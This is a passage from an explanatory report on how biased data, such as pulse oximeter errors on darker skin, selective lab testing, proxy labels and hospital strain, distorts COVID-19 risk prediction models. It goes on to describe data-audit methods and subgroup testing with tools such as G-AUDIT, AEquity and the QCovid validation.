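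The 4C Mortality Score also has a cut-off, adding 2 points only when oxygen saturation on room air is below 92%. A 52-year-old woman with one other illness who is alert and breathing 24 times a minute, with a urea of 8 mmol/L and a C-reactive protein of 120 mg/L, would score 7 points before her saturation is counted. If the oximeter shows 92% because she has dark skin, when it would have shown 91% had her skin been light, her total is 7 instead of 9.

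Her score now puts her in the group with 4 to 8 points, of whom about 10% died, instead of the group with 9 to 14, of whom 31% died. A hospital that flags patients with 9 points or more would miss her. The gap between the two death rates exaggerates the error in her own risk, because her correct score of 9 is the lowest in its group and her misread score of 7 is near the top of the other. The same misreading would lower the score of the 72-year-old man in the earlier example from 14 to 12, and he would still be flagged.

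Replacing her reading with the arterial value would not fully solve the problem. Knight and colleagues derived the score from patients' recorded saturations, which normally come from oximeters, so its points already reflect the usual oximeter errors. The distortion arises because patients with darker and lighter skin get different readings when their oxygen is equally low. If the two groups don't otherwise differ, the score will predict too few deaths among patients with darker skin.

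Other scores that use oximeters can have the same error. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring detected about 20% fewer of the breathing interruptions seen in airflow data in Black participants than in White participants, which could make Black participants' sleep apnoea seem milder. *Oxygen saturation targets for adults with acute hypoxemia*, a review of care in poorer countries, lists causes of error besides skin tone, including poor blood flow, movement, severe anaemia and device quality. Several of these may be more common where care is poor.

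### Device rules in 2026

The older international standard for oximeters did little to reveal differences by skin tone. Martin and colleagues note that it required tests on only ten people and set no requirements on skin tone. It also judged accuracy by a single number, the root mean square error:

$$A_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\text{average of } (\text{oximeter reading} - \text{arterial value})^2} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{random error}^2}$$

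Here, bias is the average error, and random error is the standard deviation of the errors. A device with a random error of 3 points and no bias has a root-mean-square error of 3 points. A bias of 1.5 points raises this only to 3.35, so a device can have a substantial bias in one group and look only slightly less accurate.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) replaced that standard in April 2026. *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) requires more participants with a wider range of skin pigmentation and sets a stricter limit on the overall error. Manufacturers must also determine how much the bias varies with pigmentation. Before the new edition, Martin and colleagues wrote that compliance with the ISO standard was expected but not mandatory in Britain.

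The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved more slowly. Its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is non-binding and advises testing the devices on at least 150 people with diverse skin tones. In October 2026 the agency put finalising the draft on its second-tier list for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Martin and colleagues also consider the draft too lenient, because it would accept a 1.5-point difference in bias across a wide range of skin tones. That is about the largest difference they found, and it was enough to cause many missed cases.

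Manufacturers have often ignored voluntary advice. Sleep Review reports that the FDA recommended testing on diverse skin tones in 2013, but that only 25% of its clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour.

Better oximeters will not correct the readings in the 2020 and 2021 records that many models were trained on. When a hospital replaces its oximeters, its models' inputs also change, mostly for patients with darker skin. This should make the inputs fairer, but the hospital still needs to check whether the old weights and cut-offs fit the new readings.

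### What a missing blood test can mean

Doctors usually order a blood test for a reason, so a missing result can be informative about the patient. For example, *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability over time* (van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) compared patients at 12 hospitals in the New York area and four in the Netherlands. D-dimer, in the last two rows, is a marker of blood clotting.

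| | Netherlands, first wave | New York, first wave | New York, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein: missing | 7% | 41% | 6% |
| C-reactive protein: median (mg/L) | 48 | 109 | 74 |
| LDH: missing | 18% | 41% | 9% |
| LDH: median (U/L) | 244 | 431 | 354 |
| D-dimer: missing | 64% | 36% | 5% |
| D-dimer: median (μg/L) | 1,100 | 477 | 307 |

In the first wave, each of the three markers was higher in the place where more results were missing. Van Klaveren and colleagues suggest that doctors there may have ordered the tests mainly for sicker patients.

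The change between New York's two waves fits this explanation. As testing became almost universal, all three medians fell by roughly a sixth to a third. Patients in the second wave may also have been less ill, since far fewer died. But the median lymphocyte count, measured in at least 96% of patients in both waves, barely changed (0.92 and 0.91). Selective testing cannot explain everything, because LDH in New York's second wave was still much higher than in the Netherlands, although fewer results were missing. Part of the D-dimer gap could come from laboratories using two different units, which differ by a factor of about two.

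Filling in missing values can add to the distortion. Suppose a hospital has 40 very ill patients with an average C-reactive protein of 120 mg/L and 60 milder cases with an average of 40. The average for all 100 is 72. If doctors test all the very ill patients but only 20 of the milder ones, the average among those tested is 93. A researcher who fills the 40 gaps with this average gives the untested mild cases a value more than twice the average for mild cases, and the 4C score would add a point for that value.

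Van Klaveren and colleagues used a better method, multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value from the patient's other data and repeats this several times to reflect the uncertainty. This works if the recorded data explain who got tested. If doctors also based testing on something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looked, the estimates for untested patients will still be too high.

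A model can instead use a missing test as a predictor, but this is risky when access to tests is unequal. Suppose a well-equipped hospital tests 100 patients, of whom 20 die, and does not test 100 milder cases, of whom 4 die. A model trained on these patients learns that an untested patient has a 4% risk of death. Another hospital has 200 patients just like these but cannot run the test. The model predicts 8 deaths there, but 24 patients die. The same error can occur within one hospital if its doctors order fewer tests for one group of patients than for another group that is equally ill.

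### The same patient with a different number

Even when everyone gets a test, the results may not be comparable. The enzyme LDH converts lactate to pyruvate and back, and laboratory kits measure one direction or the other. Makhija and colleagues give the normal range as 240 to 480 U/L for the kit used in Delhi and 135 to 250 U/L for the one the Wuhan team most likely used.

The Wuhan rule predicts death for any patient with an LDH of 365 U/L or more. A reading of 400 is normal on the Delhi kit, so without conversion the rule could predict death for someone with a healthy LDH level.

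Conversion can also be uncertain. If a hospital scales its values by the normal ranges, the result depends on which limits it uses, because the upper limits differ by a factor of 1.92 and the lower limits by 1.78. A Delhi reading of 670 becomes 349 using the upper limits or 377 using the lower limits, and only the second value leads to a prediction of death. Makhija and colleagues used a published laboratory method instead.

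In a dataset from many hospitals, differences between test kits can correlate with wealth. If poorer districts mostly use the kit that gives higher values and nobody converts the results to a common scale, a model trained elsewhere will overestimate the risk of patients in those districts.

Recording habits can have the same effect. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15 (fully alert), and the 4C score adds 2 points for anything below 15. Staff cannot properly assess a heavily sedated patient, so some hospitals leave the coma score out, while others enter 3, which adds the 2 points, or 15, which adds none.

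van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality*, examined what this does to predictions of death in intensive care, though not specifically for COVID-19. They grouped units by how often staff recorded a 3. With a cut-off of 5% predicted risk, an older model flagged 36% of survivors in the units that recorded it most often, compared with 15% in those that recorded it least. A new model, designed to be less sensitive to such habits, lowered these figures to 18% and 10%. Some of the remaining gap may be real, because units that record more 3s may also have more patients in a coma. The new model's AUC was almost the same for every race and for both sexes (0.92 to 0.93), so a comparison of those groups alone would not have revealed the problem.

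### Intensive care as a label

Admission to intensive care is a practical label because it is easy to find in the records and hospitals need to plan their beds. But it depends on both how ill the patient was and whether the hospital offered a place.

Van Klaveren and colleagues found that, in the Dutch data, the chance of admission to intensive care fell with age after 70, although older patients are more likely to die. They attribute this to a triage policy of not admitting older patients, rather than selecting patients by severity of illness. In the two hospitals with complete records, 128 of 1,296 first-wave patients under 70 (9.9%) went to intensive care. Subtracting these from the totals gives 86 of 1,337 (6.4%) for patients aged 70 and over.

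The team therefore used only patients under 70 when it tested predictions of intensive care admission on Dutch data. This avoids judging a model against a misleading label, but the results do not apply to about half of the patients in those hospitals.

A model trained on intensive care admissions for all ages would learn that being very old lowers the need for intensive care. Suppose 20 of 100 patients aged 60 and 40 of 100 patients aged 80 are ill enough to need it, but the hospital admits 18 of the 60-year-olds and 8 of the 80-year-olds. The model would then predict a risk of 18% for the younger group and 8% for the older group, although the older group has twice the need.

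The predictions are useful for estimating how many beds the hospital will fill under its current policy, but they are harmful if doctors read them as a measure of need. Older patients would get low scores because older patients before them did not get a bed, and those scores could then keep them out of intensive care even after more beds became available.

A lower admission rate does not always mean that a hospital refused care. Some older patients do not want long treatment on a ventilator, and doctors may judge that others would not benefit from it. The label does not distinguish these reasons from a lack of beds.

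Many researchers, including Castro and colleagues, combine intensive care and death into one label, so that patients who die without a bed still count as severe cases. This helps only partly, because the label misses severely ill patients who recover without intensive care. If 20 of the 32 older patients who did not get intensive care in the example die, the label counts 28 of the 40 severe cases among older patients and classifies the 12 who recover as mild.

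### When strain on hospitals changes who dies

Death is a more reliable label because it doesn't depend on a hospital's decision to admit someone to a unit, but it can still depend on how much care the hospital is able to give.

Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021) measured hospital strain in *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals* by comparing each hospital's COVID-19 caseload, weighted by severity, with its number of beds before the pandemic. The data covered 144,116 inpatients between March and August 2020. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the odds of death in the most overloaded 1% of hospital-months were twice those in the less loaded half (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 2.38). The odds rose steadily across the levels in between. Kadri and colleagues estimate that almost a quarter of the deaths were potentially due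 to strain on hospitals, though unrecorded differences in how ill patients were could account for some of them.

Doubling the odds of death would raise a patient's risk from 15% to 26%. A model that uses only age, illnesses and admission measurements gives the same prediction whether the hospital is calm or overloaded. A model trained on data from calm hospitals therefore predicts too few deaths in an overloaded one, while one trained on data from overloaded hospitals predicts too many once the pressure eases. Mortality in the New York hospitals fell from 21.0% in the first wave to 10.1% in the second, and Van Klaveren and colleagues mention better treatment and the capacity to cope with overwhelming numbers of patients as possible reasons.

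*Ethnic and regional variations in hospital mortality from COVID-19 in Brazil* (Baqui, Bica and colleagues, 2020) covers 11,321 inpatients from the first months of the pandemic. Mortality was generally higher in the poorer northern states than in the centre and south, although Rio de Janeiro also had a high rate. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and state, Pardo patients (Brazil's census term for people of mixed ancestry) died at 1.45 times the rate of White patients (1.33 to 1.58), and Black patients at 1.32 times the rate of White patients (1.15 to 1.52).

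Baqui and colleagues link the regional gap mainly to more chronic illness in less developed regions and suggest that unequal access to care, including intensive care, may contribute to the ethnic gap. The data do not show how much of either gap better care would have prevented. They also cover only people who reached hospital, so differences in who was admitted could have made the gaps larger or smaller.

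A model that predicted the same risk for everyone would underestimate the danger to Pardo patients in 2020. But their higher risk reflects the care available to them as well as the disease, and a model that includes region or ethnicity treats the effect of a full hospital as if it were a trait of the patient. Such a model can still forecast how many patients will die under present conditions, but it can mislead doctors who use it to judge who could survive with a ventilator, because the deaths of patients who didn't get one don't show whether it would have saved them.

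### Cost as a stand-in for need

A well-known example of a misleading label predates the pandemic. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra support. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

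That assumption failed because Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill White patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

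Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of risk when the model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on a national dataset and found the same bias. Training on a label that combined health and cost then reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

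This improvement required no change to the inputs, so the choice of label caused much of the bias. The new label was also imperfect, because a chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. In the KFF podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), Obermeyer discussed how far health care had come since that research.

For COVID-19, a comparable change would be to replace admission to intensive care with a measure of how badly the lungs were failing. But if researchers based that measure on oximeter readings, the label would miss severe cases more often in patients with darker skin. Arterial blood values avoid this error, but they are available only for patients whose doctors ordered the test.

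## How can training data be checked before a model is built?

Many of these problems leave traces in a dataset, so researchers can look for them before they train a model. A data audit, which consists mostly of counting, is a structured check of who is in the data, who is missing, and how staff recorded the predictors and labels.

Checking the patients' ages would have exposed one well-known failure. In a 2021 review of models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, Roberts and co-workers found that some teams had used images of children as their examples without COVID-19. Most COVID-19 patients with chest images are adults, so a model can do well on such data by telling children from adults, without learning anything about the disease. Testing the model on more images from the same sources would not reveal the problem.

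These models diagnose infection rather than predict its outcome, but a mortality model can fail in the same way if most deaths come from one hospital and most survivors from another. Drukker and colleagues describe two other faults that an audit can catch. Public datasets sometimes contain the same images under different identifiers, so a team that merges them may test its model on patients who were also in the training data. A team that excludes X-rays from portable machines probably also excludes many of the sickest patients.

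### An audit of an invented hospital

An audit has six steps:

1. Name the deployment population.
2. Compare the training data with it by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and severity.
3. Count the outcomes in each group as well as the patients.
4. Compare missing values between groups.
5. Ask who could not enter the data.
6. Ask whether the label means the same for everyone.

Suppose a teaching hospital wants to train a mortality model on 2,000 of its COVID-19 inpatients, 260 of whom died. Every hospital in the region will use the model, so the deployment population is all adults admitted there with COVID-19. A regional register shows who they are.

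| Group | Share of deployment population | Share of training data | Training patients | Deaths | C-reactive protein missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 20% | 30% | 600 | 12 | 10% |
| 50–69 | 35% | 40% | 800 | 80 | 11% |
| 70 and over | 45% | 30% | 600 | 168 | 11% |
| Women | 45% | 46% | 920 | 100 | 11% |
| Poorest areas | 40% | 20% | 400 | 60 | 30% |
| All other areas | 60% | 80% | 1,600 | 200 | 6% |
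| Under 50, poorest areas | 10% | 6% | 120 | 4 | 30% |
| On oxygen at arrival | 50% | 40% | 800 | 200 | 4% |
| Ethnicity not recorded | 5% | 15% | 300 | 54 | 14% |

The data have a good balance of men and women, but too few old patients and only half the expected share of patients from the poorest areas. Such gaps can make a model perform worse for the underrepresented groups. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* tested models that flag abnormal medical images and found that performance for a group rose almost linearly with the group's share of the training data. The correlation was 0.98 for sex and 0.97 for age, but only 0.68 for race, with wide variation between experiments.

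A dataset can match the population and still have too few patients in some groups. Only four of the 120 younger patients from the poorest areas died, so the 95% confidence interval for their death rate runs from about 1% to 8%. If these patients' share of the hospital's data matched their share of the population, there would be 200 of them and about seven deaths. The hospital would need about 3,000 to observe 100 deaths. For a small group with few deaths, a team therefore has to collect data on more patients than the group's share of the population would suggest, usually from several hospitals.

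Patients from the poorest areas are five times as likely as others to lack a C-reactive protein result. Doctors test sicker patients more often, so the hospital should next check whether severity explains the gap. Suppose that among patients on oxygen, the result is missing for 20 of the 160 from the poorest areas (13%) and for 12 of the 640 others (2%). Severity, at least as measured by oxygen use, then doesn't explain the gap. The hospital should find the actual cause, because a model could otherwise learn to treat a missing result as a sign of mild illness.

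The table leaves out people who never reached the hospital, so the fifth step needs outside sources such as death registrations and test results. If 45% of COVID-19 deaths among residents of the poorest areas happened outside hospital, compared with 25% elsewhere, the training data are missing a larger share of the fatal cases from those areas. Some of these people may have been in care homes or not wanted hospital treatment, which a death register does not show.

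The researchers' exclusions need the same scrutiny. A rule about admission times removed nearly all patients of multiple races from one version of the N3C data. Here, 18% of patients without a recorded ethnicity died, compared with 12% of the others. Excluding those without a recorded ethnicity would remove 15% of the patients but 21% of the deaths.

In the last step, the team compares the label between groups of patients who were about equally ill. For example, a team considering a label that combines death and intensive care might find that 40% of all patients on oxygen went to intensive care, but only 25% of those from the poorest areas did. The gap could come from a lack of beds, differences in age, or differences in severity that oxygen use does not capture. The team cannot tell which from these figures alone, so it should ask the doctors who decide on admissions. It could also use death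 within 30 days as the label, if it can link its records to the death register.

### Two formal comparisons

With dozens of variables, it helps to have a common scale for the differences. The standardised difference divides the gap between two datasets by the typical spread of the variable. For a yes-or-no characteristic with share p_T in the training data and p_D in the deployment data, it is

$$d = \frac{p_T - p_D}{\sqrt{\frac{p_T(1-p_T) + p_D(1-p_D)}{2}}}$$

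The measure is −0.45 for the poorest areas, −0.31 for patients aged 70 and over, and 0.02 for women. Researchers often treat values above 0.1 or below −0.1 as worth investigating. Unlike a significance test, the measure does not flag trivial differences just because the datasets are large.

However, the standardized difference (d) can miss small groups. If a group makes up 0.4% of the deployment population but is missing from the training data entirely, d is only −0.09. It also compares only one variable at a time. If half the patients in each dataset are poor and half are over 70, both differences are zero, even if the poor patients are mostly young in one dataset and mostly old in the other.

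A classifier can find such combinations. The team pools the two datasets, removes the hospital names and trains a model to predict which dataset each record came from. An AUC near 0.5 means the model cannot distinguish one dataset's records from the other's.

A low AUC does not rule out a serious gap in the training data. A classifier that uses only whether patients live in the poorest areas would have an AUC of 0.60 here, although the training data have half the share of these patients that they should. Conversely, an AUC near 1 may only mean that two laboratories use different units. The team therefore has to check which variables the classifier relies on.

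Neither method detects differences in factors that nobody recorded, or a change in how predictors relate to death, such as one caused by a new treatment.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

An outside team can do such an audit only if the people who made the dataset describe it properly. STANDING Together, an international project, sets out what they should report. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the project (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*).

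The project used a Delphi process, in which participants vote on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording in between. In the first online round, 194 people voted on 30 draft items, and 106 did so in the second. A third round, with 71 voters, dealt with one late addition. Twenty-six people then met in Birmingham in June 2023 to discuss every item, and they kept the 29 with at least 70% support. The team also tested the drafts on datasets for COVID-19, heart failure and breast screening.

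Eighteen of the items are for people who make datasets. They should explain where the data came from, which groups are missing and why, and how many patients have "unknown" or "other" recorded for characteristics such as ethnicity. They should report missing values by group and any measurements that are less accurate for some groups, such as pulse oximeter readings. They should also explain who chose the labels and whether any label is a stand-in for something else, such as the cost of a patient's care used to represent how much care they need.

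The other 11 items are for people who use the data to build or test a model. They should decide in advance which groups the model might serve badly, check that these groups are in the data, and report the model's performance for each group, with its uncertainty. If they find a risk, they should plan how to monitor and reduce it.

The recommendations do not set a list of groups or a minimum number of patients or deaths. This makes them usable in many countries, since the groups that matter, such as caste or ethnicity, may differ from place to place. But a team could document the invented hospital's data perfectly and still have only four deaths among younger patients from the poorest areas. Alderman and colleagues ask teams that cannot meet an item to say so, and want readers to see this openness as a strength.

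The participants broadly agreed, but the study did not test whether models built on well-documented data make better predictions. The online votes were also a weak filter, because removing an item required at least 75% of voters to oppose it, and no item was removed. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have accepted most items because they were tired.

The guidance shows some early signs of uptake. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, includes the project in its plans for medical software as a tool for identifying bias. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2025), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors, recommends the guidance to journal editors. Neither is evidence of how many datasets follow it.

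### G-AUDIT: looking for shortcuts

Software can automate parts of an audit. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT, which looks for shortcuts, patterns that are associated with the outcome in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of photographs from a cancer clinic, which often include a ruler for measuring tumours. A model can learn to associate rulers with cancer, which doesn't help someone taking a picture with a phone.

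Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how the tool scores each attribute, such as age, hospital or camera type. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. Detectability is how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the prediction model's input data. An attribute that scores high on both may be a shortcut.

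In the invented hospital, the uncertainty about death is 0.557 bits. Knowing whether a patient was on oxygen reduces it by 0.061 bits, while knowing whether they came from the poorest areas reduces it by only 0.0006 bits (G-AUDIT also adjusts for the number of categories). Oxygen use has high utility, but it is a sensible predictor. Area looks harmless because death rates were similar (15% and 12.5%), although the data include only half as many patients from the poorest areas as they should, and many of those patients' tests are missing. G-AUDIT therefore can't replace a comparison with the deployment population, and a doctor has to judge which of its warnings matter.

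Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on three kinds of data. In a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, the year and the original height and width of the image had the highest utility (about 0.05) and detectability (0.86 to 0.89). These attributes probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.42) but had a utility of zero. However, the analysis left out images with any missing attribute, and the patients in those images may have differed from the rest.

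The tool checked clinical notes for shortcuts that a model could use when judging whether doctors had used stigmatising language. Medical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. But specialty can be a proxy for both, since all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

The most relevant test for COVID-19 used 34,386 intensive care records, with death as the label. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature, which the dataset codes as a negative number. Ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure were also easy to detect. To estimate the possible harm, the team added an artificial attribute with a known link to death, trained models on it and then reversed the link in the test data. The results suggest that some real attributes could lower the AUC by up to 0.2 in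 the worst case. Such a complete reversal would be rare in a real hospital, but a change in who gets tested could weaken the link between an attribute and death.

### AEquity: which data to collect

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a tool meant to help researchers decide whether to collect more data from one group or change the label. The team, led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. They train it on small samples from each group and measure how quickly its errors fall as the samples grow. From this they estimate the sample size each group needs, on a logarithmic scale where a difference of 1 means that one group needs about twice as much data as the other.

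If two groups with the same label have very different values, the label may not mean the same for both. Gulamali and colleagues tried this on the data Obermeyer and colleagues had used to expose the bias in predicted costs. With only 1,024 patients, the values for high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (0.36 to 0.52) when the label was total cost, but did not clearly differ (−0.04 to 0.16) when it was the number of chronic conditions. The tool thus identified the better label, though the researchers already knew which one that was.

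For chest X-rays, the team used the values to decide which patients to add to the training data. The gap in AUC between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. These are the AUCs for four of the nine diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
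| Fluid in the lungs | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

For the first two diagnoses, predictions improved a lot for Black patients and got no worse for White patients. For pneumonia, the gap shrank only because the model got worse for White patients, and for consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material) it got worse for both groups. A smaller gap is not an improvement if nobody gets better predictions, so researchers should always report each group's AUC as well as the gap.

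The team also predicted deaths among 47,261 participants in a US health survey. It reported reducing the gap in AUC by up to 80%, but it used more data from Black participants and, at the same time, switched from predicting death within one year to predicting death within five. A hospital that needs to know who will die this month can't use a five-year outcome instead. The choice to favour Black participants is also puzzling, because the published procedure gives priority to the group with the higher value, which was White participants (7.0 against 6.6).

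Gulamali and colleagues did not test the tool on COVID-19 patients. They point out that the tool cannot identify the cause of a difference, such as poor access to care, if the dataset has no information about that cause.

Faults in training data are often easier to find than to fix. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, audited data on US diabetes patients, then gave more weight to under-represented groups and added indicators for missing values. In the new model, which predicted who would return to hospital, the largest difference between racial groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 0.21 to 0.12. But error rates became less equal, with the ratio between groups falling from 0.44 to 0.29, where 1 means equal. The AUC barely changed (0.648 to 0.640). In a second dataset, of insurance claims, the difference in the share flagged grew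 slightly, from 0.69 to 0.73.

### When the audit lacks data

Training data can be audited by ethnicity or income only if those details were recorded. Alderman and colleagues report that this information is often too poor to show how well a dataset represents different groups. Even studies of fairness often leave out socio-economic status. Wang and colleagues reviewed studies whose main subject was equity in health care AI, and of the 20 that analysed data, 16 looked at race or ethnicity but only eight at socio-economic status. All but one of the 20 used data from US patients.

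Missing entries can make a comparison nearly meaningless. Suppose the invented hospital recorded ethnicity for 1,700 of its 2,000 patients, and 170 of those (10%) belong to a minority group. Depending on who the other 300 are, the group's true share could be anywhere from 8.5% to 23.5%. If its share in the region is 20%, the hospital cannot know whether the group is under-represented.

Recorded values can be wrong too, for example when staff guess a patient's ethnicity instead of asking. Alderman and colleagues recommend letting people report such characteristics themselves wherever possible. A hospital can estimate deprivation from a patient's address without asking about income, but some people in poor areas are well off, and homeless patients may have no address.

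Privacy rules can limit what hospitals collect or share, often for good reason. In some countries, a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison. A table showing four deaths among younger patients from the poorest areas could also let neighbours identify them. Alderman and colleagues suggest publishing totals for each group when individual records would be too risky. Totals for single characteristics are safer than detailed breakdowns, but they would not show that only four younger patients from the poorest areas died. A hospital could solve this by running the detailed audit on its own computers and telling outside researchers only which groups are too small for reliable predictions.

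## What do tests by subgroup show?

To find out whether a model's predictions are wrong for particular groups of patients, researchers have to run the finished model on new patients and calculate its performance separately for each group. An audit can't show this, even if it shows that only four younger patients from the poorest areas died. Several teams have tested COVID-19 models by subgroup. They rarely found that a model ranked patients by risk much less accurately in one sex or ethnic group than in another, but few of them checked whether the predicted risks were right in each group.

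### What to report for each group

Suppose the region from the audit example tests a mortality model on 1,760 new patients. Its hospitals flag anyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%. A useful report would look like this, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Poorest areas | All other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 160 | 1,600 |
| Deaths | 20 | 200 |
| Deaths the model predicted | 16 | 200 |
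| O:E | 1.25 (0.82–1.85) | 1.00 (0.88–1.14) |
| AUC | 0.78 (0.66–0.90) | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) |
| Deaths flagged (sensitivity) | 16 of 20, 80% (58–92%) | 160 of 200, 80% (74–85%) |
| Survivors flagged (false positive rate) | 42 of 140, 30% (23–38%) | 420 of 1,400, 30% (28–32%) |

The rows of the table measure different things, so none can replace another. The AUC is the same in both groups, but the model predicts four too few deaths among patients from the poorest areas. A report has to give the last two rows at the cut-off doctors use. It should also give the number of patients who could not be assigned to a group. In the second British wave, for example, Knight and colleagues had no recorded ethnicity for 13% of their patients.

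### Why small groups settle so little

Only patients who died count towards sensitivity. A group of 160 patients may sound large enough, but its sensitivity of 80% rests on 20 people. The intervals for the percentages in the table come from Wilson's formula, where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of deaths (or of survivors, for the false positive rate) and z is 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

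With 20 deaths, a sensitivity of 80% has a confidence interval from 58% to 92%. With 200 deaths, the interval runs from 74% to 85%. Ten times as many deaths narrow the interval only to about a third of its width.

This is why "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a model works equally well for two groups. Suppose the model really predicts 80% of deaths in one group and 70% in the other. With 200 deaths in the first group and 20 in the second, a standard significance test would detect the gap only about one time in five. An interval for the difference is more informative. In the table, the two groups have the same sensitivity, but the data are compatible with a true sensitivity that is anywhere from 22 percentage points lower to 13 points higher for patients from the poorest areas than for the others.

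Testing many groups makes it more likely that some chance differences will look real. Comparing ten groups on four measures takes 40 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about two of them will look significant even if the model works equally well for every group. Researchers can set a stricter threshold for each test, but then they miss more real differences. It helps to choose the groups and measures in advance, and to check whether a difference appears again in other patients.

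The choice of measure can also decide the verdict. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* compared nine models that grade COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using images from 814 patients. It counted a model as biased if any of three things happened:

- the model's agreement with radiologists differed significantly between groups
- its sensitivity for moderate or severe disease differed by more than 0.1
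- the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate averaged more than 0.1

Only the winning model passed the test of agreement. The runner-up passed the other two tests. A fixed limit of 0.1 also doesn't account for group size. If a model has the same true sensitivity of 0.8 in two groups, one with 20 severe cases and one with 200, then more than a quarter of the time the measured sensitivities will differ by more than 0.1.

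### Qcovid by ethnicity and deprivation

The largest subgroup test is *An external validation of the QCovid risk prediction algorithm* (Nafilyan, Humberstone and colleagues, 2021), which applied the QCovid models to 34.9 million adults in England over two periods in 2020. The models' predicted risk of death includes the chance of catching COVID-19. In the first period, the C statistic was 0.935 for men and 0.945 for women. Performance was generally similar across ten ethnic groups and five levels of deprivation, and was lower only within age bands, as in other studies.

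*Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, the study that produced the models, had reached the same conclusion with data on 2.2 million people. But its test data contained only 1,722 deaths in the first period. If the ethnic mix was the same as in its training data, about seven of these deaths were among Chinese people and 27 among Bangladeshi people, and the study split each group further by sex. The national test is much stronger because it included 107 Chinese and 179 Bangladeshi deaths in the first period, though it had fewer than 30 in each group in the second.

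Both results mainly concern how people are ranked by risk, and age accounts for much of that ranking in every ethnic group because the people are aged 19 to 100. Nafilyan and colleagues also ranked people by their risk relative to a White person of the same age and sex with average deprivation and no other risk factors. The top 5% on this ranking included 41% of the men who died in the first period, while the top 5% by full predicted risk included 66%.

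Nafilyan and colleagues report four measures for each ethnic group and deprivation level: the C statistic, two other measures of how well the predictions separate higher-risk from lower-risk people, and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. None of these directly measures whether the model predicted the right number of deaths in a group, and their counts suggest that it may not have. The rates below are calculated from those counts and not adjusted for age.

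| Group | Deaths, January–April 2020 | Per 100,000 | Deaths, May–July 2020 | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White British | 22,462 | 78 | 12,018 | 42 |
| Black Caribbean | 732 | 195 | 124 | 33 |
| Black African | 398 | 76 | 62 | 12 |
| Indian | 800 | 86 | 216 | 23 |
| Pakistani | 426 | 63 | 123 | 18 |
| Bangladeshi | 179 | 69 | 29 | 11 |
| Chinese | 107 | 58 | 27 | 15 |
| Most affluent fifth | 4,993 | 67 | 2,842 | 38 |
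| Most deprived fifth | 6,190 | 97 | 2,249 | 35 |

In the first period, Black Caribbean people died at 2.5 times the White British rate, and people in the most deprived fifth died at almost 1.5 times the rate in the most affluent fifth. In the second period, both groups had slightly lower rates than their comparison groups. The predictions hardly changed, because the model applied the same equations to the same people's earlier records.

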